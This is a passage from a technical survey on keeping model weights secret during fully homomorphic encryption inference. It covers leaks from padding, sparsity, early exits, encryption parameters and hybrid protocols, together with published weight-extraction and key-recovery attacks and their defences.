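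Adding a fourth ciphertext full of zeros can widen this range, since the evaluator can't tell encrypted zeros from real data. But the owner's padding rule has to give models of different sizes the same count. If everyone knows that one ciphertext in every set is a dummy, it hides nothing. If the owner always rounds up to a power of two, a count of four could mean anything from 65,537 to 131,072 values, or 513 to 1,024 per token. The fourth ciphertext adds a third to the elementwise work, such as adding two sets of values or applying an activation function.

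An evaluator who knows the number of ciphertexts but not how values are packed into them learns only an upper limit on the number of values, because many programs leave slots unused. In the gesture-recognition part of mmFHE, for example, one data layout uses only 1,536 of each ciphertext's 16,384 slots to reduce the number of later rotations.

The rotations can undo this protection. If a program stores rows of 768 numbers one after another and has to line up neighbouring rows, it needs a rotation by 768 slots and a key for that distance. The evaluator then knows the exact width, however many dummy ciphertexts the owner adds. Using a standard set of keys for every model would stop the keys from revealing the width, but the program would still reveal it because it has to specify each rotation. To hide the width, the owner would have to space the rows farther apart, for example at intervals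 of 1,024 slots.

### Skipped zeros and other shortcuts

Two sets of weights are guaranteed to look the same to the evaluator only if both use the same circuit. Some optimisations break this condition by tailoring the circuit to the weights.

The most obvious shortcut is to skip multiplications by zero. Gao and colleagues' method for multiplying an encrypted matrix by an encrypted vector stores and processes only the matrix's non-zero entries. On matrices from real applications, it was on average more than 100 times faster than existing methods and used less than a fifth of the memory. An owner who has pruned a model would find the method very attractive.

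A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has one million weights, not counting biases. If 90% of them are zero, storing all the weights takes 31 ciphertexts of 32,768 slots, but the 100,000 non-zero ones fit into four. An evaluator who sees four tightly packed ciphertexts learns something about the weights, though it is very general: between 98,305 and 131,072 of them are non-zero, so about 87% to 90% are zero.

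The positions of the zeros would reveal much more. There are so many ways to place 100,000 non-zero weights among a million positions that knowing the right one is worth up to

1,000,000 × (−0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9) ≈ 469,000 bits

of information. Anyone who learned the positions would know 900,000 of the weights exactly, although only the ones that contribute nothing to the layer's output.

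In the design by Gao and colleagues, the server does not learn the positions. The matrix's owner sends the column positions unencrypted to the party that supplies the vector, which uses them to arrange its data. If the matrix were a layer of a model, that party would be the user. Gao and colleagues argue that revealing the positions is harmless in many applications, such as a public road network with private traffic data, but acknowledge that in others, such as patient records, the pattern may be the main secret. A pruned model probably falls between the two, because its pattern is a product of training but isn't enough to run the model.

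A shortcut for ternary weights, which can only be −1, 0 or 1, reveals far more. *FHE-MENNs* (Folkerts and Tsoutsos) describes how REDsec, an existing FHE framework, avoids multiplying by such weights. It keeps an input unchanged if the weight is 1, ignores it if the weight is 0, and reverses its sign if the weight is −1, so anyone who has the list of operations can work out the weights. The shortcut makes the program much faster, and revealing the weights this way is harmless in REDsec because the server owns the model. *Fiona* also uses ternary weights for speed, again on a server that holds them unencrypted. To hide the weights from a third party running such a model, the owner would have to encrypt them and give up the shortcut.

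An owner can close all these leaks by treating every weight alike, including the zeros. In the example layer, that means working with 31 ciphertexts instead of four. The owner could also publish a pruning pattern chosen without looking at the trained weights, which would keep some of the speed but might make the model less accurate.

### Early exits

FHE inference is so slow that stopping early is tempting. Folkerts and Tsoutsos studied networks with several exits, each of which gives a preliminary answer. The server sends the encrypted preliminary answer to the user, who decrypts it and tells the server to stop if the answer's confidence seems high enough. In their tests, this improved accuracy by about one to seven percentage points compared with ordinary networks that took the same time.

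The evaluator can't branch on an encrypted value, but the user can decrypt it and decide whether to exit early, and the evaluator sees that decision. Some kinds of image are easier to classify than others, so the exit an image takes reveals something about what it shows. In one network, about 80% of aeroplane images left at the first exit, compared with about 30% of lorry images.

The server guessed the class of a single image from the exit alone and was right 15.8% to 23.5% of the time, depending on the network, compared with 10% for a random guess among the ten classes. When a user sent 90 to 100 images of the same class, the server was right 46% to 67% of the time.

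A network with E exits can leak at most log₂(E) bits per image. For five exits this is 2.32 bits, less than the 3.32 bits needed to identify one of ten classes with certainty, but the leak adds up over many images.

This attack reveals the user's data but no weights. The server in the study owned the model and used its knowledge of how often inputs of each class left at each exit. A third party evaluating encrypted weights would see how often users' inputs stop at each exit, which hints at the model's confidence but would not identify any particular weight.

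Folkerts and Tsoutsos considered several remedies:

| Remedy | Remaining leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always run the whole network | None from the exits | No time saved |
| Choose the exit before sending the image | None, if the choice doesn't depend on the image | Difficult images may get a less accurate answer |
| Make every class equally likely to leave at each exit | Other features, such as brightness | Accuracy fell by 2.5 to 11.5 percentage points |
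| Send a bundle of images and stop a fixed number at each exit | Which encrypted images stopped, unless the user shuffles them | The user needs several images at once |
| Do the same, but select the images under encryption | None from the exits | About 11.3% more work in one network |

Bundling with encrypted selection is the best of these for a user with many images, because it keeps most of the speedup. The 11.3% is an estimate for one small network, and the overhead would depend on how much data passes through the selection step at each exit.

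### Encryption parameters

An owner must also choose the size of the ciphertexts and the range of their coefficients. Larger settings allow more multiplications before the noise becomes a problem but slow every operation, so software usually picks the smallest settings that suit the model.

According to Nocker and colleagues, anyone who sees the chosen parameters in the CKKS version of HE-MAN can work out the maximum number of multiplications in the model and the largest range of its intermediate values, but not the exact architecture or any of the weights. The range depends on the weights, because larger weights tend to produce larger intermediate values, but it is a single summary of the whole model.

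Parameters reveal more if the owner chooses them separately for each layer, because each layer's settings then reflect its size and depth. Reagen and colleagues did this in Cheetah, which made encrypted inference up to 11.7 times faster for the image classifier VGG16 and up to 5.5 times faster for ResNet50.

Using the same parameters for every model would remove the leak but add a large overhead for small models. HE-MAN's smallest standard setting for CKKS uses polynomials with 4,096 coefficients of up to 109 bits each, and its largest uses 32,768 coefficients of up to 881 bits each. A ciphertext at the largest setting is about 65 times bigger but has eight times as many slots, so the program needs roughly eight times as much memory per value if it can fill them all.

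Large models need bootstrapping, and a program that regularly refreshes its ciphertexts this way can use the same encryption parameters at any depth. Jayashankar and colleagues used one set of parameters for models from a small image classifier to Llama3-8B. The evaluator therefore can't tell these models apart by their encryption parameters, but it can by the number of bootstrapping steps, which is 997 for BERT-Base and 5,890 for Llama3-8B.

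### Dummy layers and rounded dimensions

Cheetah uses a hybrid method in which the user's computer computes the activation functions, so the user learns the number and shape of the layers. Reagen and colleagues suggest that a model's owner could hide these by enlarging the layers and adding layers that do nothing, but they leave both ideas to future work and do not measure the overhead. If the weights are encrypted, the same methods could also hide the number and shape of the layers from an evaluator.

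The owner can enlarge a layer by adding rows and columns of encrypted zeros. By Cheetah's formula, a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs takes 18 multiplications with 32,768 slots. Rounding both dimensions up to 1,024 raises this to 32, a 78% increase. The evaluator then sees a 1,024 by 1,024 layer and can't tell whether any of it is padding.

Adding a dummy layer is simple in models like Llama3-8B, where each layer adds its result to its input. If a layer's encrypted weights are all zero, its result is zero and the input passes through unchanged, apart from a little noise. Llama3-8B has 32 layers, so eight dummies would increase the computation by about a quarter. At Cerium's speed with plain weights, this would add about 11 seconds to the original 43, and encrypted weights would take longer.

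These disguises work better the more models share them. If ten owners all round their models up to 40 layers of the same width, an evaluator can't tell the architectures apart. But it still learns the maximum size, and every model takes as much computation as the largest in the group.

### Universal circuits

Universal circuits are a more general way to hide a function. *Efficient and Scalable Universal Circuits* (Alhassan, Günther and colleagues, 2020) defines a universal circuit as one that can imitate any circuit up to a given size. The owner supplies an encrypted description of the real circuit as an additional input, and the evaluator runs the same universal circuit whichever circuit is described. Computing a secret function on secret data in this way is called private function evaluation.

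A universal circuit hides how the parts of the real circuit are connected and what each one does. According to Kolesnikov and Schneider (2008), it still reveals the circuit's size and its number of inputs and outputs.

Sadeghi and Schneider (2009), in *Generalized Universal Circuits for Secure Evaluation of Private Functions*, applied universal circuits to a small neural network that classifies sonar signals. The network has 60 inputs, 2 outputs and 12 units. An earlier method had hidden its structure by placing it in a grid of five layers with 15 units each, but the grid revealed the maximum number of layers and units. Sadeghi and Schneider compared the grid with two universal circuits. The first hides only the connections between the 12 units, while the second also hides the number of units, revealing only that there are at most 75.

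| | Grid of 75 units | Hidden connections | Hidden connections and number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates for the units (at most) | 99,750 | 15,960 | 99,750 |
| Extra gates for the connections (at most) | None | 2,304 | 27,371 |
| Data sent | 4.2 MB | 0.79 MB | 5.4 MB |
| Time | 11.3 s | 4.0 s | 13.4 s |

Hiding the connections added only about 14% to the number of gates. Hiding the number of units as well made the circuit seven times larger, mostly because it had to include 63 unneeded units. The times are for garbled circuits, another cryptographic technique, on a laptop from that period, so they are of little use for estimating the speed of FHE today. The gate counts are a better guide to the relative overhead.

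The connections were cheap to hide because Sadeghi and Schneider treated each unit as one large building block. When they estimated the cost of hiding every elementary gate separately, using an earlier type of universal circuit, the overhead for the same 12 units was more than four million gates instead of 2,304. For large circuits with k gates of two inputs each, their formula for the most compact type comes to about

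19 × k × log₂ k

gates. A circuit with a million gates would grow to about 380 million.

Universal circuits seem a poor fit for large language models, whose connections are very regular. Much of what an owner might want to hide is the number of layers and their widths, and a universal circuit hides these only if it is large enough for the biggest model it might have to simulate. It therefore needs the same padding as adding dummy layers and rounding up dimensions, plus extra gates to hide connections that are hardly secret.

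### Encrypted processors

A newer approach builds a small processor out of FHE operations and encrypts the program along with the data. The evaluator performs the same operations in each cycle, without knowing which instruction they carry out. *OUF* (Delfour and Killijian, 2025) describes a related scheme that lets a client outsource a computation while hiding the function's structure, type and identity from the server. The client supplies both the function and the data, which is a simpler setting than a service where the model and the input belong to different people.

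In *HEGIDE*, Dumezy, Ye and colleagues (2026) write that practitioners have often had to choose between exposing their program and accepting an impractical slowdown. Their encrypted processor runs on CKKS and handles 16-bit numbers. By running many program threads in parallel, it averages 6.4 milliseconds per cycle, which gives it about a hundred times the throughput of comparable systems.

This may be fast enough for a short proprietary formula, such as a credit score with a few hundred steps. But even if the processor completed one multiplication per cycle, the earlier example layer, with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, would take almost two hours. At that rate, Llama3-8B would take more than a year and a half to process each token, because each one needs about eight billion multiplications. Cerium, which leaves the architecture and weights visible to the evaluator, processed 128 tokens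 in 43 seconds.

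## By what routes have weights leaked from encrypted inference?

The published attacks depend on decrypted results or on someone breaking the protocol, not on a semi-honest evaluator watching the circuit. In one attack, a dishonest server passes the encrypted weights to a customer who can decrypt them. In others, the customer reads or alters the values passed between a network's layers. The most complete of these recovered nearly exact weights for an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters, but needed about 536 million runs of the model.

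### A server that works with a customer

When an owner sends encrypted weights to a third-party server, the owner and the customer can each hold a key, so decrypting an answer takes both keys. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) examines a system of this kind. The server combines the encrypted weights with the customer's encrypted input and sends the encrypted answer to both parties. The owner uses its key to remove part of the encryption, and the customer removes the rest.

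This protects the model from a semi-honest server, which sees only ciphertexts. But a dishonest server that cooperates with a customer can send the encrypted weights instead of the answer. The system deliberately prevents the owner from reading customers' answers, so the owner can't detect the substitution and unwittingly helps decrypt its own model. Sperling and Kulkarni reason from the protocol and report no attack on a running service, but their argument is simple and convincing.

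The proposed remedy is a result check. The owner hides test values in a few of the ciphertext's slots and shuffles the slots, so the server doesn't know which results the owner will check. The customer first decrypts a scrambled version of the results and sends the owner a hash (a short fingerprint) of the test results. If the hash matches the one the owner calculated, the owner gives the customer what it needs to unscramble the answer, without ever seeing the answer.

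In the paper's main example, the owner reserves two of 1,024 slots, which reduces the number of values the system can process at once by 0.2%. Ignoring the negligible chance that someone breaks the encryption or the hash, the probability of stealing k weights unnoticed is at most

(1022 / 1024)ᵏ

An attacker has a 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ chance of stealing all 32,768 weights of a small model, even by spreading the theft over 32,768 requests.

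Small thefts are much harder to catch. By the same formula, a thief who takes ten weights has a 98% chance of going unnoticed, and that chance falls below half only after about 355 weights. Reserving half the slots would cut the chance for ten weights to less than one in a thousand, but it would halve the system's capacity. Two slots are probably enough for most owners, since a thief can do little with a few hundred weights. Sperling and Kulkarni add that the server is likely to be run by a company that could lose its contract if caught.

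The check also doesn't yet support programs that rotate the slots, as many encrypted matrix multiplications do. It makes the circuit deeper, so the 0.2% is only part of its overhead. When a check fails, the owner can't tell whether the server or the customer cheated, so a malicious customer could get an honest server blamed.

### Hybrid inference

Fully encrypted inference spends much of its time on bootstrapping. In Orion, a fully encrypted system, bootstrapping took 63% to 82% of the total time, according to measurements in *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025). Hybrid inference avoids bootstrapping by using the customer's computer between layers. The server does each layer's multiplications and additions on encrypted values. In the simplest version, the customer's computer then decrypts the results, applies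 the activation function and sends them back re-encrypted.

Biswas and colleagues built a hybrid system called SAFHIRE. At its fastest setting, it took 114 seconds per image on the small image classifier ResNet-20, while Orion took 866.5 seconds on the same hardware. The customer has to stay online throughout because every layer requires another exchange of messages.

The server in these systems usually belongs to the model's owner, so the customer is the potential thief. A customer who can choose a layer's input and read its output can work out the weights with ordinary algebra. Biswas and colleagues confirm that the customer would recover them exactly if the system had no further protection.

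| Design | Who computes the activation functions | What the customer is meant to see |
|---|---|---|
| Fully encrypted | Server | Final answer |
| Hybrid with secret shares | Server and customer together | Final answer |
| Simple hybrid | Customer | All intermediate values |
| Hybrid with shuffling, such as SAFHIRE | Customer | All intermediate values, in a secret order |

### Altering the secret shares

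In hybrid systems with secret shares, the server and the customer use secure multiparty computation to apply an activation function jointly. Each holds a random-looking share of every intermediate value, and neither share alone reveals anything about the value. Many of these protocols assume that the customer is semi-honest.

Chen and Fan (2022), in *SEEK*, showed that a customer can learn about the weights if that assumption is wrong. The customer changes its own share, which also changes the hidden value without the server being able to detect it, and then checks whether the final answer changes. In their test, the model returned only the name of the most likely class, the least informative kind of answer.

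The attack worked on a PyTorch version of ResNet-18, which despite its name is much larger than ResNet-20. It took an average of 45.8 runs per parameter and recovered the weights with an average error of about 0.004%. At one run per second, recovering the whole model would take about 17 years, although an attacker could work on the layers in parallel because the attack recovers each one independently.

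Network depth limited the attack on activation functions in SGX, but it doesn't limit this one, because the protocol lets the customer interfere at every layer.

Chen and Fan recommend protocols that check whether the customer has altered its shares. The first of these, Muse, was published in 2021 together with an earlier attack of the same type. Such checks need considerably more computation and communication. Alternatively, the whole computation can stay encrypted on the server, leaving the customer no intermediate values to alter. Chen and Fan also considered shuffling the values within a layer, but expected this to make their attack harder by only a constant factor.

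### Shuffled layers

SAFHIRE relies on the server shuffling each layer's results into a secret order before sending them to the customer. ReLU acts on each number separately, so the customer can apply it without knowing the order. The server then restores the original order in the next round. A layer with 512 outputs has 512! possible orders, far too many to try.

*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, ESORICS 2026) found that a good deal of information still reaches the customer. The attacker breaks no rules, because SAFHIRE allows customers to send any input. The leak comes entirely from results that the customer is supposed to decrypt.

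Kim and Lee first show that the encryption noise doesn't protect the model. SAFHIRE's values lie on a grid whose spacing the customer knows, for example 1/256 for eight-bit values. Decryption is correct only if the noise is smaller than half that spacing, here 1/512, so the customer can remove it by rounding to the nearest grid point. The customer then has the exact values, but in an unknown order.

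The test used a ResNet-20 with 21 linear layers and 0.27 million weights, running on Zama's Concrete software, which relies on TFHE, the same type of FHE that SAFHIRE uses. Each layer required one more query than it has inputs, for a total of 5,712 queries. The attack recovered its target in all 21 layers without error.

It recovered each layer's weights but not their original order. For each input to a layer, the customer gets a list of the weights that connect it to the outputs, sorted from smallest to largest. The customer knows which input each list belongs to in the first layer, but not in later layers, because there the server also reorders the inputs.

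Take a later layer with two inputs and three outputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Output 3 | −3 | 4 |

The customer would learn that one list is −3, 0, 2 and the other is −1, 4, 5. It would not know which list belongs to which input, or which weights lead to the same output. The number of different layers that fit these two lists is

3! × 3! × 2 = 72

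The widest layers of ResNet-20 have 576 inputs and 64 outputs, so there are far too many possibilities to search. If a layer has biases, each number in a list is a weight plus a bias, and the customer generally can't separate the two.

The first layer is more exposed than the sorted lists suggest. Biswas and colleagues accept that a customer could learn the layer's whole weight matrix except for the order of the outputs, which they treat as protection. Reordering a layer's units together with their connections doesn't change what a network computes, so the customer would have nearly everything in that layer even without the order.

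Changing the order of the outputs for every query didn't stop Kim and Lee's attack, which still made no errors. They estimate that if the order of the inputs changed too, attacking the widest layer would take about 5,400 queries instead of 577. In simulations, they also recovered the sorted lists without error for eight larger image classifiers, with up to 58 million weights, and for a vision transformer with 86 million.

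Some other systems that use shuffling are not affected. Kim and Lee explain that STIP and Centaur, two systems for transformers, keep intermediate values encrypted or secret-shared and show the customer only the final output.

### What a sorted summary is good for

The lists identify a model reliably. Kim and Lee trained 20 copies of ResNet-20 that differed only in their random starting point and could tell every pair apart. They then fine-tuned 15 models from five of the copies and traced each one to the right parent. A customer could therefore find out that a company had built its product on somebody else's model, a fact the company may want to keep secret.

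The evidence that the lists help someone copy a model is weaker. Statistics from the lists raised the accuracy of a substitute trained on the original model's answers by up to 3.1 percentage points. With 5,000 training queries, the substitute was 74.7% accurate, but it was still 74.0% accurate when Kim and Lee used the same statistics from an unrelated model. Most of the gain therefore came from knowing what a trained network of this type generally looks like, not from the original model's weights.

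### Adding noise between layers

Biswas and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument based on differential privacy, a standard for limiting how much an observer can learn from a small change in the data. Their guarantee holds only if the noise on each result is already large enough to blur neighbouring values. Kim and Lee prove that noise small enough for correct decryption can never meet this condition. They also object that the guarantee makes two inputs to one model hard to distinguish, whereas the owner needs two models to be hard to distinguish.

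A server can add more noise on purpose. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the answers less accurate, but leave the measurements to future work. Kim and Lee made them for ResNet-20:

| Noise, as a multiple of the correct-decryption limit | Average of the largest error in each list | Models identified | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 20 of 20 | 82.2% |
| 1,000 | 1.02 | 1 of 20 | 59.0% |
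| 5,000 | 6.34 | 1 of 20 | 10.1% |

The largest amounts of noise reduce identification to one model in 20, which is no better than guessing, but they also ruin the classifier. Kim and Lee conclude that no amount of noise both protects the model and leaves it usable. At 100 times the limit, the lists are no longer exact and accuracy has not dropped, so an owner who cares only about hiding the exact weights might disagree. But a customer can average out much of the noise by repeating queries, so the extra noise mainly slows the attack.

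Kim and Lee consider it more promising to change what the customer receives or may send. The owner could keep every layer on the server, split the work between servers that don't cooperate, or disguise the results with a secret transformation that does more than reorder them. It could also require a cryptographic proof that each input is well formed. At least some of these defenses bring back the overhead that shuffling was meant to avoid.

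### Circuit privacy

The ciphertext containing the final answer may carry information about the weights, even if the customer decrypts nothing else. Döttling and Dujmovic (2022) explain in *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles* that the standard definition of FHE security protects the encrypted data but not the computation performed on it. The definition concerns observers without the secret key, and the customer has that key.

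The noise in an encrypted result can reveal information about the computation that produced it. For example, if a server multiplies an encrypted number by an unencrypted weight of 3, it also triples the noise. A customer with the key can both read the answer and measure the noise in the result, and so may learn something about the weights. A scheme with circuit privacy prevents this by making the result look like a fresh encryption of the answer, whatever the server did to produce it.

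One might hope to achieve this by adding a fresh encryption of zero to the result. Kluczniak, in *Circuit Privacy for FHEW/TFHE-Style Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Practice*, explains that this isn't enough, because the old noise is still there. The traditional remedy, noise flooding, drowns it in random noise that is far larger. If the old noise is at most B₁ and the server picks the new noise evenly from a range that extends to B₂ on either side of zero, the old noise changes what the customer sees by a statistical distance of at most

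B₁ / B₂

To bring this down to 2⁻⁸⁰, a common target, the new noise has to be about 10²⁴ times larger than the old. According to Kluczniak, the ciphertext then needs more than 110 bits for each coefficient, while schemes of this type typically use 32 to 54. This makes the keys larger and every operation slower.

Kluczniak's own method builds the randomness into bootstrapping. Cleaning one ciphertext this way takes 0.9 to 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.14 to 0.27 seconds for ordinary bootstrapping. Only the final outputs need it, so if each score had its own ciphertext, it would add about 9 to 13 seconds for a classifier with ten classes and 15 to 22 minutes for one with 1,000 classes on a single processor core. The implementation uses no parallel processing, so it could be made faster.

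Both papers present defences, and neither extracts a model from the noise. Many forms of circuit privacy assume that the customer generated its keys and ciphertexts honestly. Döttling and Dujmovic construct a scheme that protects the computation even when the customer did not.

### When decrypted answers endanger the key

The approximate scheme CKKS has a further weakness. Its decrypted results include the noise that protects the secret key, as a small error that might turn a 7 into 7.0003. Decryption combines the ciphertext with the key in a linear equation, so for someone who has both the ciphertext and the full result, noise included, only the key is unknown. Li and Micciancio showed in 2021 that such an observer can recover the key, according to *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026). *HE-OFT* (2026) adds that the observer doesn't need to know the correct answer.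 *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) reports that researchers have since found key-recovery attacks on several widely used FHE libraries, including attacks against exact schemes, which cryptographers had long believed were immune.

A stolen key exposes a model's weights only if they are encrypted under that key. If the customer's key encrypts only the customer's data and the server holds plain weights, a stolen key exposes the data but not the model. The owner is at risk when its own key encrypts the weights and it releases decrypted answers to someone who can also see the ciphertexts. Suppose the cloud provider that evaluates the encrypted model is also one of the owner's customers. As a semi-honest evaluator, it could follow the protocol exactly, work out the key from the answers it receives rather than from watching the circuit,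 and decrypt the whole model.

The usual remedy is to add fresh noise to each answer before releasing it. OpenFHE, a widely used FHE library, supports this, but *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* warns that the protection can fail if the owner chooses the settings for one computation and the server performs another. An observer may also be able to average out the noise across many answers. The owner therefore has to set the noise for the exact circuit and the number of answers it plans to release. *HE-OFT*, which splits the key between several parties, expects noise large enough for the full guarantee to make the decrypted results less precise.
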